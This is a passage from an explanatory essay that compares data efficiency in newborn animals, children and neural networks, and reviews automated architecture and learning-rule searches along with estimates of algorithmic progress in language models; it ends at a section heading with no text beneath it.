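Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine. For each of the chicks' four rearing conditions, they recorded 80,000 images from a camera on a simulated agent's head and used them to train vision transformers without labels. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to which, without a convolutional network's built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together. The main version learned to represent frames from the same 300 milliseconds in similar ways, since such frames usually show the same thing.

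In the main comparison, these transformers did as well as the chicks or better. Untrained transformers did worst, and performance rose with the number of training images, so most of the ability came from experience. Convolutional networks trained the same way did 7.3 per cent better than the transformers, so built-in assumptions about space may help with this task, but they aren't essential. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, had already trained convolutional networks on simulated views from the chambers.

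The transformers had more opportunities to learn than a chick does, but from less varied material. Their 80,000 images make a little over two hours of video at ten frames a second, but they went through the set 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal takes in about 430,000 images on its first day. At that rate, a chick would take in about 3 million in its week with the object.

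The networks and the chicks were also tested differently. The researchers tested each network by training a simple classifier on labelled images of both objects. In the main comparison, these images covered 11 of the 12 ranges of view, whereas the chicks had seen one object from one range, without labels. When the classifier learned from a single range, the transformers still matched the chicks, and a version without labels scored above chance. The experiment is good evidence that a generic network can learn the features needed to recognise an object from a new angle. It is weaker evidence that the network could do everything the chick does, because the chick also inherits a drive to stay near the object, whereas the researchers chose the network's objective.

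### Video from a child's head

Researchers cannot raise a baby in such a chamber, but they can record what it sees with a head-mounted camera. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) trained networks on about 200 hours of video recorded this way from one child over two years. The networks had no labels and no built-in knowledge of objects. On tests of visual recognition, the best of them averaged about 70 per cent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Video from two other children gave similar results.

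Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues (2024) added language by training a network to associate words with the video frames that accompanied them. They used 61 hours of one child's video, with some 37,500 transcribed utterances. Given a word and four frames from the same child's video, the network chose the right frame about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Its score fell to about 35 per cent with photographs of single objects on a plain background.

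So a learner can begin to connect words with things without inborn rules for learning words. But the experiment didn't compare the network with the child on the same test. The video covered only about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours between the ages of 6 and 25 months. This makes the network's success more impressive, but its poor score on new photographs could be due to a lack of data.

### A hundred million words

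The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences a child hears are consistent with infinitely many grammars, just as 2, 4, 6, 8 is consistent with infinitely many curves. Children still learn the same complex rules, so he concluded that they must be born with constraints specific to language, which he called Universal Grammar. Linguists call this the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*.

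Since 2023, researchers have tested related ideas in the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition. Entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. For comparison, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children process syntax much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

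After the first round of the BabyLM Challenge, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) concluded that a model can learn robust linguistic generalisations from as much language as a person hears, though not yet in a way that plausibly resembles human learning. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest official results. The organisers now limit how often a model may reread its data, so a model in the 100-million-word track can process at most a billion words in total. No new entry in that track beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. In the 10-million-word track, the best entry averaged 58.3 across language tasks, one point above GPT-BERT.

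The fourth round, which Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. One team that followed the new rules built models that learn how to divide words into pieces (*Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, 2026). These models scored 78 per cent on BLiMP, a grammar test, compared with 75 per cent for GPT-2, a standard model.

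BLiMP consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. PoSH-Bench works in the same way, but concentrates on constructions that linguists cite in arguments about the poverty of the stimulus. Bazin and colleagues collected these scores, among others:

| Test | Network | Words of training text | Score | Guessing |
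|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | GPT-2 | 10 million | 66% | 50% |
| BLiMP | GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% | 50% |
| BLiMP | GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% | 50% |
| PoSH-Bench | GPT-2 | 50 million | 69% | 50% |
| Choosing the right rule for questions | Small transformer | About 10 million | 26% | 50% |

An individual person scores roughly 90 per cent on BLiMP, so GPT-BERT comes close. But a third of its training text came from Cosmopedia, which a larger language model wrote, so GPT-BERT may have benefited indirectly from far more than 100 million words.

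The last row of the table concerns a classic example, how English forms yes-or-no questions. To turn "The boy who is hungry is crying" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A simpler rule would move the first "is" and produce "Is the boy who hungry is crying?" Both rules work for short sentences such as "The boy is crying", which are much more common. The small transformer, trained on transcripts of conversations with children, favored the simpler, wrong rule about three times out of four.

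Chomsky's supporters can cite this result, but it doesn't show that children need Universal Grammar, since a better general-purpose learner might have chosen the right rule. The high BLiMP scores don't refute Chomsky either, because the test mostly covers constructions that are common in any text. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the experiments don't settle the matter.

They draw a stronger conclusion, that networks and children learn differently, from another comparison. GPT-2 scored 61 per cent on BLiMP whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. If networks learned as children do, the kind of text should presumably matter. This is not very convincing, because the kind of text did matter on PoSH-Bench, where GPT-2 scored 65 per cent after training on 10 million words of child-oriented text and 49 per cent after the same amount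 of Wikipedia. Also, nobody has tested how much difference it would make to children to learn from Wikipedia instead of conversation.

The most useful comparison for engineers is between GPT-2 and GPT-BERT, which has a modified architecture and learns to fill in missing words as well as predict the next one. Charpentier and colleagues trained both on the official BabyLM text, without Cosmopedia, for ten passes. After 10 million words, the best versions of GPT-BERT averaged 57.3 on the language tasks, while GPT-2 averaged 55.4 after 100 million. The better design therefore outweighed a tenfold difference in data, though some of the gain may come from more careful tuning. Engineers found this design without anything like evolution's search. In contrast, the most popular approach among entrants, presenting the text in a helpful order, has not given consistent gains when people choose the order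 by hand.

### Adding the prior instead of the data

Researchers who know what a learner should expect can try to build that expectation directly into a network. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, did this with artificial languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. In one language, each string is one or more copies of AB (AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on). This resembles the way English speakers can add one phrase after another, as in "the key in the box on the shelf by the door".

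McCoy and Griffiths wrote a program that generates languages by combining a few basic operations, such as repetition and choice, and that produces simple rules more often than complicated ones. The program defines their *prior*, which is how likely each language is before the learner has seen any examples. They then used MAML, the method described earlier, to search for good starting weights for a network. A copy of the network trains on one generated language and is tested on new strings from it. MAML adjusts the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would do better on the test, and repeats this with many languages.

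They tested the resulting network on 56 languages that were not in its earlier training. An ordinary network with the same architecture needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian program, which works with explicit rules and probabilities, to reach the same level of performance. The network with the distilled prior needed only slightly more examples than the Bayesian program. It learned each language in at most two and a half minutes, while the program took up to seven days. When trained on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children, it learned some features of syntax better than an ordinary network did, including *recursion*, which lets phrases contain other phrases of the same kind. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same method to learning concepts.

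The tenfold saving contrasts with what Shuvaev and colleagues found with their simulated genome, where inherited weights improved a network's initial performance but didn't make it learn the same task faster. This is probably because their method copied the weights of networks that had already learned the task. MAML adjusts starting weights to improve how well the network performs after some practice, much as natural selection would if young animals had to learn quickly to survive. An outer search can therefore produce a fast learner by changing only the starting weights, as long as it rewards fast learning.

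However, McCoy and Griffiths supplied the prior themselves, and they tested it on languages with rules of the same general kind. The method also worked less well with transformers than with LSTMs, an older type of network. To do the same for general intelligence, an engineer would first have to know what a good general learner expects of the world. If nobody can write those expectations down, they have to come from data or another search.

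### How many ancestral words reached the genome

Grimmer thinks BabyLM sets the wrong limit. A child hears perhaps 100 million words, but evolution shaped the child's brain over a much longer period, and the competition gives a network no way to compensate for this. By his estimate of 730 billion ancestral words, mentioned earlier, GPT-3's training data would make up much of the difference.

The comparison only works if the words affected the genome. In a rough model, selection removes the less successful half of each generation, which is one yes-or-no choice about each genotype, or one bit. With 20-year generations, 100,000 years allows about 5,000 bits, enough to store roughly a hundred words of plain text. That is one bit for every 146 million words in the comparison.

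Sexual reproduction lets selection act on many genes at once, so the true figure could be much higher. The essay *In the long run, only the fundamentals matter* puts the genetic difference available for storing this kind of inborn knowledge at 8 megabytes at most. Even if all of that were used for language, evolution would have kept one bit for every 11,000 words. The match between Grimmer's figure and GPT-3's training data is therefore almost certainly a coincidence.

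His proposal for changing the competition doesn't depend on that match. He would let entrants use as much data as they like in the outer search, limit each simulated childhood to what a child hears, and test the result on languages new to the network. The computation looks feasible. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word, so a BabyLM model with 120 million parameters that processes a billion words needs about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A line of 5,000 such childhoods would take about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took enough computation to simulate more than 100,000 of these lines.

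Finding enough languages would be harder. The largest collection of child-appropriate text that Bazin and colleagues describe covers more than 45 languages, but it has 100 million words for only some of them. Researchers would probably have to invent most of the languages, as McCoy and Griffiths did, so the researchers' assumptions would shape what the network inherits. A network with 120 million parameters may also be too small to learn as well as a child, however good its starting point.

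### Why people need less data

GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 times as much language as a child hears, by the BabyLM standard, and Llama 3 on about 150,000 times as much, or roughly 15 trillion tokens. These ratios exaggerate the difference in efficiency, because the models also learned chemistry, law and dozens of languages from that text. For a single skill, the gap can be much smaller. According to Charpentier and colleagues, some BabyLM entries do about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so the extra trillions of tokens add little to basic grammar.

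The gap is wider elsewhere. The BabyLM entries remain well below people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, models trained on up to 100 million words scored between 52 and 55 per cent on a test of world knowledge, where guessing gives 50. The competition's organisers also found that such models couldn't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the internal circuits for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. This in-context learning is the quickest way language models learn, but acquiring it seems to take at least 25 times as much language as a child hears.

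Inherited expectations could explain part of the gap, as Zador argues, and McCoy and Griffiths showed that such expectations can reduce the need for data. *In the long run, only the fundamentals matter* objects that language is too recent for evolution to have built much knowledge of it into the brain. People also learn mathematics and programming, which no ancestor needed. This is a good argument against detailed inborn grammar, but a weaker one against general expectations, such as that the parts of a thing can have parts of their own. Those would help with all three subjects and could be much older than language.

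Children also see and handle the things people talk about, which could explain why networks that learn only from text do so badly on questions about the world. Helen Keller, the essay's counterexample, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and still became highly intelligent, but she could see and hear until then, and afterwards she learned through touch. BabyLM's results with pictures are also inconclusive. No entry has beaten the organisers' own models in the image track in the past two rounds, but only one team entered in 2025, and the organisers suspect that the way they supply the images holds models back.

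The essay argues that the problem is the learning algorithm, specifically the combination of deep networks and gradient descent, which has hardly changed in principle since 1986. According to the essay, inherited weights only give a learner a head start and a better architecture only divides the data it needs by a constant, while the learning algorithm determines how fast it improves. But that constant can be very large. In the image-blurring example, the convolutional architecture reduced the data needed by a factor of 116,500, which is comparable to the whole ratio between Llama 3 and a child. And McCoy and Griffiths made a network learn faster by changing only its starting weights.

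The missing piece may still be a better learning algorithm. If so, engineers could look for it by training small models on about as many words as a child encounters, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a large model. They couldn't be sure that an improvement found this way would also help large models. Developers already have trillions of words to train those on, and need them to learn as efficiently as a child mainly for tasks that nobody has written much about.

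## Experiments in which machines search for architectures and learning rules

A computer can run small design experiments in place of people. It proposes a design, trains it, keeps it if it does well and then proposes another. Researchers have run many such searches since about 2016, at first mostly for architectures and later for learning rules too. The results are the most direct evidence of how much of the design work a machine can take over.

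### One search from start to finish

In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) evolved networks that sort small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, into ten categories. Each network's "DNA" was a graph whose vertices were the layers' outputs and whose edges were convolutions or plain connections, with adjustable properties such as filter size. The DNA also included the learning rate, which sets how large a step training takes. All 1,000 networks in the starting population had a single layer and no convolutions, so they performed very badly.

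The search then repeated four steps:

1. A computer picks two networks at random and compares their accuracy on 5,000 photographs that neither has trained on.
2. It deletes the less accurate network and copies the other.
3. It makes one random change to the copy from a list of 11, such as inserting a convolution, removing one, or adding a connection that skips some layers.
4. It trains the copy for about 28 passes through the other 45,000 photographs, measures its accuracy and adds it to the population.

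Each run took a few days on 250 computers working in parallel. The final networks from five runs averaged 94.1 per cent correct on new photographs, and the best got 94.6 per cent. The best hand-designed network of the time got 96.7 per cent. An average run used 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Cotra's estimate of the computation in a human lifetime.

Unlike an animal's offspring, each copy also inherited its parent's trained weights in every layer whose shape had not changed. When the researchers turned off this inheritance, accuracy fell to 92.2 per cent in the same running time.

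They also tried choosing the parents and the networks to delete at random, and reached only 87.3 per cent. The seven-point difference isn't quite a fair measure of the effect of selection, because random choice produced mostly small networks that trained quickly, and it used about 450 times less computation in the same number of days.

Some evolved networks also had flaws that an engineer would notice, such as two convolutions in a row with nothing between them, which are mathematically equivalent to a single linear operation. Like natural selection, the search could also get stuck on a design that no single change would improve. Larger populations and a temporary increase in the mutation rate helped.

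### A space full of good designs

The next generation of searches started from much better material. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used a set of architectures that other researchers had designed. Every network in it is a stack of small modules called cells, and people fixed the way the cells are stacked. The search decides only what happens inside two kinds of cell. Each cell has five steps, and each step picks two inputs and applies one of eight common operations to each. The first step has two possible inputs to choose from and the fifth has six, so the number of designs for one cell is

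(16 × 24 × 32 × 40 × 48)² ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴.

Two kinds of cell give about 3 × 10²⁹ combinations, some of them equivalent. The search tried 20,000 of them, using 450 graphics processors (GPUs) for about a week.

Real and colleagues deleted the oldest network at each step rather than the worst. Training results depend partly on chance, so a network that scored well by luck could otherwise stay in the population for the whole run and be copied many times. Under this rule, a design survives only if its descendants also train well.

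The researchers enlarged the best design by hand, and it then scored 82.8 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 81.5 per cent for the best hand-designed network they listed. It was the first evolved image classifier to beat hand designs. But a reinforcement learning search in the same space had already found a network that scored 82.7 per cent, so it is unclear how much the search method mattered.

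In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested this by picking designs at random, the simplest possible method. They searched the same space as DARTS, the gradient-based method described earlier, and reduced the computation per design in two ways. *Early stopping* abandons unpromising designs after a little training. *Weight sharing* trains one common set of weights for all the designs, so that the computer can score each one without training it separately.

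| Search method | Space | Average error on CIFAR-10 | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution with ageing | Earlier cell-based space | 2.55% | 3,150 |
| Reinforcement learning | Earlier cell-based space | 2.65% | 2,000 |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | DARTS space | 2.78% | 10 |
| Random, with weight sharing | DARTS space | 2.85% | 9.7 |
| Random, with early stopping | DARTS space | 3.03% | 9 |

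DARTS did slightly better than random search with weight sharing on images. On a language task, random search was slightly better in one run and slightly worse in another. Its image result was somewhat lucky, since six separate runs averaged 2.92 per cent error.

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) tested eight methods of neural architecture search (NAS) on five sets of images. They compared the networks each method found with the average network drawn at random from the same search space. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the search did worse than the random average.

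They also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space. The worst classified 96.18 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly and the best 97.56. Replacing the available operations with deliberately inferior ones lowered the scores by 0.18 points, while changing how they trained the same eight random architectures made a difference of more than three points.

These results show where the improvement over older networks came from. If A₀ is the accuracy of an older design, A_S the average accuracy in the new space and A* the accuracy of the design that the search finds, then

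A* − A₀ = (A_S − A₀) + (A* − A_S).

The first bracket is what people contributed by choosing the space and the training method, because anyone could get it by picking a design at random. Only the second bracket is what the search contributed. In the DARTS space that can't be much more than half a point, since even the best of the 214 random designs was only 0.53 points above the average.

These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether machines can find good architectures unaided, because people had already removed nearly all the bad ones. Selection seems to have mattered far more in the less restricted space of 2017. In the more restricted spaces, the small differences between the remaining architectures are also hard to measure. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice from different random starting points, about a quarter of all pairs changed places in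 the ranking.

### Starting from arithmetic

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to remove human designs from the search space. Their search built whole learning programs from 65 mathematical operations, nearly all of the kind taught in high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the right answer. All three started empty, and mutations inserted, deleted or changed lines of code.

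Good programs are very rare in such a space. The researchers first measured this on *linear regression*, or fitting a line to data. Even when programs had the right length and used only the necessary operations, only about one random program in ten million did better than a standard method. On somewhat harder versions of the task, as few as one in a trillion did. Evolutionary search was five times as efficient as random search on the easiest version, and its advantage grew as good programs became rarer.

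In another experiment, the programs had to imitate a small neural network. When the researchers scored them on a single network, the evolved programs contained that network's weights as fixed numbers in their code. Fixed weights no longer worked when each program was scored on many networks with different weights, and the search instead found *backpropagation*, the standard way of calculating how each weight should change. This fits Grimmer's point that inborn answers become less useful when the environment keeps changing.

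The researchers had helped, though, by allowing only operations that a two-layer network uses in this experiment. The search had to arrange them in the right order but did not have to pick them out from a larger set.

The researchers removed these restrictions for the main experiment, in which programs had to tell two kinds of object apart in shrunken photographs. The search ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. At the reported speeds, it went through roughly 10 to 40 trillion programs, many of them duplicates that it detected and skipped. The best program got 84.1 per cent right on the full-sized photographs, compared with 82.2 per cent for a two-layer network whose settings the researchers had tuned with the same total computation. The program used several techniques that people had already invented, including adding noise to the input and combining weights from different stages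 of training.

The search also adapted programs to the amount of training data. In a separate test with only 80 training examples, it added noise inside the network, which discourages overfitting, in 8 of 30 runs. It never did so with 800 examples.

AutoML-Zero doesn't contradict Byrnes's claim, made a year later, that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm. The search found two-layer networks trained by backpropagation, but backpropagation was already known, and such networks were far from the state of the art in 2020. The search space couldn't express convolutions. Real and colleagues had to go through the winning code by hand, because some of its settings were good only by coincidence on the tasks used in the search. The experiment does count against the broader idea that automated search can only adjust settings in an algorithm that people wrote. But the programs were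 so small that one processor core could test thousands of them each second, and nobody can test a general learner that quickly.

### Networks that work before training

Another way to reduce the computation each trial needs is to skip training. Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, searched for architectures that would work almost regardless of their weights, much as a duckling can swim soon after hatching. They gave every connection in a network the same weight and tested it with six values of that weight, from −2 to 2. The search favored networks with high average scores and few connections as parents of the next generation. Mutations added a connection, inserted a unit or changed what a unit computes.

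The table gives average rewards on three simulated control tasks, for the evolved networks and for ordinary hand-designed ones.

| Task | Network | One random weight for all connections | Best single weight | Each weight trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | Evolved | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| | Hand-designed | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walking on two legs | Evolved | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| | Hand-designed | −107 | −35 | 347 |
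| Driving a car | Evolved | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| | Hand-designed | −85 | −37 | 906 |

So an architecture can give a network a fair amount of skill. A similar search produced a network that recognised about 92 per cent of handwritten digits without any weight training, close to the 94 per cent that Shuvaev and colleagues got from weights generated by a simulated genome. The evolved networks started out ahead, but after ordinary training they were no better overall than the hand-designed ones.

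The evolved networks failed when each connection got its own random weight, because they depend on the connections having consistent signs. The evolved network that drove the car also needed a separate, trained network to interpret the images.

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) leaves a standard network's weights at their random values and searches for a part of the network that already works. The method gives each connection a score, adjusts the scores by gradient descent, and uses only the highest-scoring connections. This could be called a search for an architecture or a form of training in which each connection is either on or off. Either way, the scores were fitted to data, which matters more than the label when asking who does the designing.

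### Learning rules that beat hand-written ones

Evidence since 2021 has been less favourable to Byrnes's claim. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary search over short programs to find Lion, a rule for updating a network's weights. Lion mixes the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones and uses only the sign of the result. It moves every weight by the same amount in the direction the sign indicates, apart from a small pull towards zero. The paper reports that Lion matched or beat the standard rule, AdamW, on a range of tasks. But the search improved only one part of a human design. It started from AdamW, people simplified the program it produced, and Lion still relies on backpropagation to supply the gradients.

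Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind provided a stronger counterexample in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025). They had a machine discover the rule an agent uses to learn from reward. People usually write this rule. For example, an agent may predict its future reward, then move that prediction towards the reward it received plus its next prediction. The researchers replaced the hand-written rule with a second network, which reads a stretch of the agent's experience and sets targets for what the agent should do and predict. Some of the predictions had no assigned meaning, so the search could find useful things to predict.

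Researchers at DeepMind had a population of agents learn to play 57 Atari video games using a learning rule that was itself being adjusted. They calculated how a small change in the rule would have affected the agents' later rewards, then changed the rule to increase those rewards. The resulting rule scored higher on these games than the best rules people had written, including the one used by DeepMind's MuZero. It also outperformed established methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used in the search.

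This refutes the claim that no state-of-the-art result comes from a learning rule designed by a machine, but it refutes less of the reasoning behind that claim. People still chose the games, the form of both networks and some of the predictions, and the agents used ordinary backpropagation to move towards their targets. Atari games also give feedback within seconds or minutes. Byrnes's argument was strongest for learners that need months of experience before anyone can judge them, and this work did not test any.

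Two other results from 2025 are much less relevant to the claim than their publicity might suggest. AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, keeps a collection of programs, uses language models to suggest changes to them, and scores each new version with automatic tests. It found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method of its kind, which dated from 1969. Google reports that AlphaEvolve also made a calculation used in training its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened the training by 1 per cent. This speeds up an existing learning algorithm without changing the algorithm.

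*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language models propose new architectures, program them and analyse the results. The paper reported that the system found 106 state-of-the-art designs in 1,773 experiments, which took 20,000 GPU-hours. All were variants of linear attention, which needs less computation than the standard attention mechanism that transformers use to relate words to one another. Other researchers soon criticised the title's comparison with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, because the evidence came from small models and showed only small improvements.

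The criticism is fair, and the earlier trouble with random starting points strengthens it. If 1,773 designs were equally good and their scores varied only by luck, the best would typically score about 3.4 standard deviations above the average. ASI-Arch retested promising designs at a larger size, which removes some of the luck. But part of each design's score came from a language model's opinion of it, and the larger networks were still tiny by 2025 standards. Even if all 106 designs hold up, they belong to a family of architectures that people invented and they learn by the usual rules, so Byrnes's claim about learning algorithms would stand.

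### Clune's proposal and the price of a trial

In *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms, the AI researcher Jeff Clune argues that learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning and that the design of AI itself should be next. Building general intelligence by hand would require discovering every necessary part and then getting them all to work together. Clune instead proposes a system that searches for architectures and learning algorithms and generates the environments in which the resulting agents learn. He takes natural evolution as proof that this kind of process can produce general intelligence, though he expects to need shortcuts.

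Grimmer considers generating environments the hardest and least explored part of the plan. POET, which Clune helped develop, has made some progress with simple worlds. It generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and makes the courses harder as the walkers improve. Some walkers crossed courses that others couldn't learn by training on them directly.

The main objection is Byrnes's point about how much computation each trial needs, since judging a design for a general learner may take a full training run. Suppose each candidate needed as much computation as training Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A search with 20,000 candidates, like the one with ageing, would take 10³¹ FLOP. A search with ten trillion, like AutoML-Zero, would take 5 × 10³⁹ FLOP, not far below Cotra's figure for all of evolution.

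Testing designs at a thousandth of the scale would bring the smaller search down to 10²⁸ FLOP, or 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. But the design that does best in a small trial may not do best at full scale. When Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS four times, the design with the lowest error after 100 passes through the data had the highest after 600. Abilities that appear only after a lot of training are a worse problem. For example, a search that stopped each trial at a hundred million words probably wouldn't reveal which designs are good at in-context learning.

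The DeepMind experiment suggests a better answer to the objection, because it improved the rule while agents were still learning. It traced the rule's effect through a limited number of learning steps and corrected the rule many times within each agent's lifetime. The best rule took about as much experience as three ordinary training runs on the 57 games, so the formula *N* × *c*, with one score per lifetime, greatly overstates what such a search requires. But changes to the rule that help only much later have little influence on the corrections, and the most valuable features of human learning may be of that kind.

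Another shortcut is to avoid the expense of retraining a language model by changing only the code around it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which Clune also worked on, is a programming assistant that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that perform better. Its score on a set of programming tasks rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model inside it stayed the same throughout, so the search could not improve how that model learns.

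### AI agents as researchers

Language models can also make a search less random. Random mutations are usually harmful, but a model trained on the research literature can propose changes with a rationale and use the results to propose better ones. In principle, this could reduce the number of trials in the way that Byrnes expected human programmers to.

AI companies report that their models already do much of this work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic stated that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, compared with a share in the low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

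Both figures come from the company itself, which used its own models to rate who leads the work. They also cover everything from data handling to testing, so they don't measure how many new architectures or learning rules Claude has contributed. Code is an especially poor guide to that, because a person may think of a new kind of attention and leave all the programming to a model.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) ran an independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, turned out similarly.

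Two cases are a small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may judge other answers harshly. Still, the split between engineering and research affects how much computation an outer search needs. An agent that can program any experiment saves researchers' time, but each experiment uses as much computation as before. To shrink the search, agents would have to choose experiments well and interpret the results correctly.

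## What the record of engineered AI systems shows

Automated searches have supplied only a small part of the design of leading AI systems. People designed the rest, so the record since about 2012 is the most direct test of whether engineers can replace evolution's search with their own. It also gives an idea of how much searching they had to do. That depends on whether progress came mainly from new architectures, which the engineers' outer search found, or from training similar designs with more data and chips, which is the inner search.

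### Counting progress in computation

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured both kinds of progress in the same unit, computation. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its number of parameters, *P*, and the number of tokens it trains on, *D*:

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β.

Increasing the model's size shrinks the second term, and adding data shrinks the third. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited model size and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6*PD* FLOP, so the formula also gives the computation needed to reach a particular loss.

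Ho and colleagues then assumed that each year's improvements in method had the same effect as increasing parameters and data by a fixed percentage. They fitted this version to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, that trend amounts to a 22,000-fold gain. The computation used in training runs grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective computation grew 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, nearly 60 per cent of that growth came from using more computation. A second method of attribution put the contribution of scale at 60 to 95 per cent.

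By this analysis, the move to transformers in 2017 was worth about as much as a sevenfold increase in computation, with a plausible range of 3 to 46. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold gain. But the main model assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a huge one. Ho and colleagues warn that this may be false, and that no two models in their data differ by a factor of 22,000.

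### One change of slope

Call the part of the loss above *E* the reducible loss. Suppose it falls as a/C^s for an old architecture and as b/C^t for a new one, where *C* is the computation used in training. If the old architecture reaches some loss with computation *C*, the new one reaches it with less, by a factor of

(a/b)^(1/t) × C^(1 − s/t).

When *s* and *t* are equal, the second part is 1, so the saving is constant and the whole line moves sideways on a graph with logarithmic axes. When *t* is larger than *s*, the line is steeper and the saving grows as *C* increases.

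Developers can easily match a constant-factor saving in compute by using more compute. Computing budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a threefold saving equals about nine months of growth. A steeper slope, where performance improves faster as compute increases, can let developers reach a level of performance that would otherwise take more compute than they have.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for changes of slope by training small networks of different kinds. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading networks for language before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach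 2.5. Given the transformer's measured exponent of 0.093, lowering the loss from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 27 times as much computation for a transformer and about 100 times as much for an LSTM.

They also took a modern transformer and undid four kinds of improvement made since 2017, such as better ways of encoding word order. This made the transformer less efficient but hardly changed the slope. The gains over an LSTM, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (their figure for a notable 2023 model), are as follows.

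| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The second row refers to a 2022 correction to how developers divided their extra computation. They had been putting too much into larger models and too little into more data.

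If these figures are right, a single architectural discovery, the transformer, accounts for about a quarter of the growth in effective computation, and the million-fold growth in actual computation accounts for nearly two-thirds. The two contributions aren't really separable, though, because the transformer provides its 352-fold gain only when training uses a large amount of computation. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 may amount to only about a 20-fold gain.

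The weak point is the extrapolation from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that projecting the results across five more orders of magnitude is heroic. Epoch AI read a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP from an earlier version of the LSTM study. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25 per cent either way, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. The transformer's importance is therefore fairly secure, even though the figure of 352 is uncertain.

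An architecture that improves faster with scale may perform no better than its rivals, or worse, in the small trials that automated searches depend on.

### Better text for similar networks

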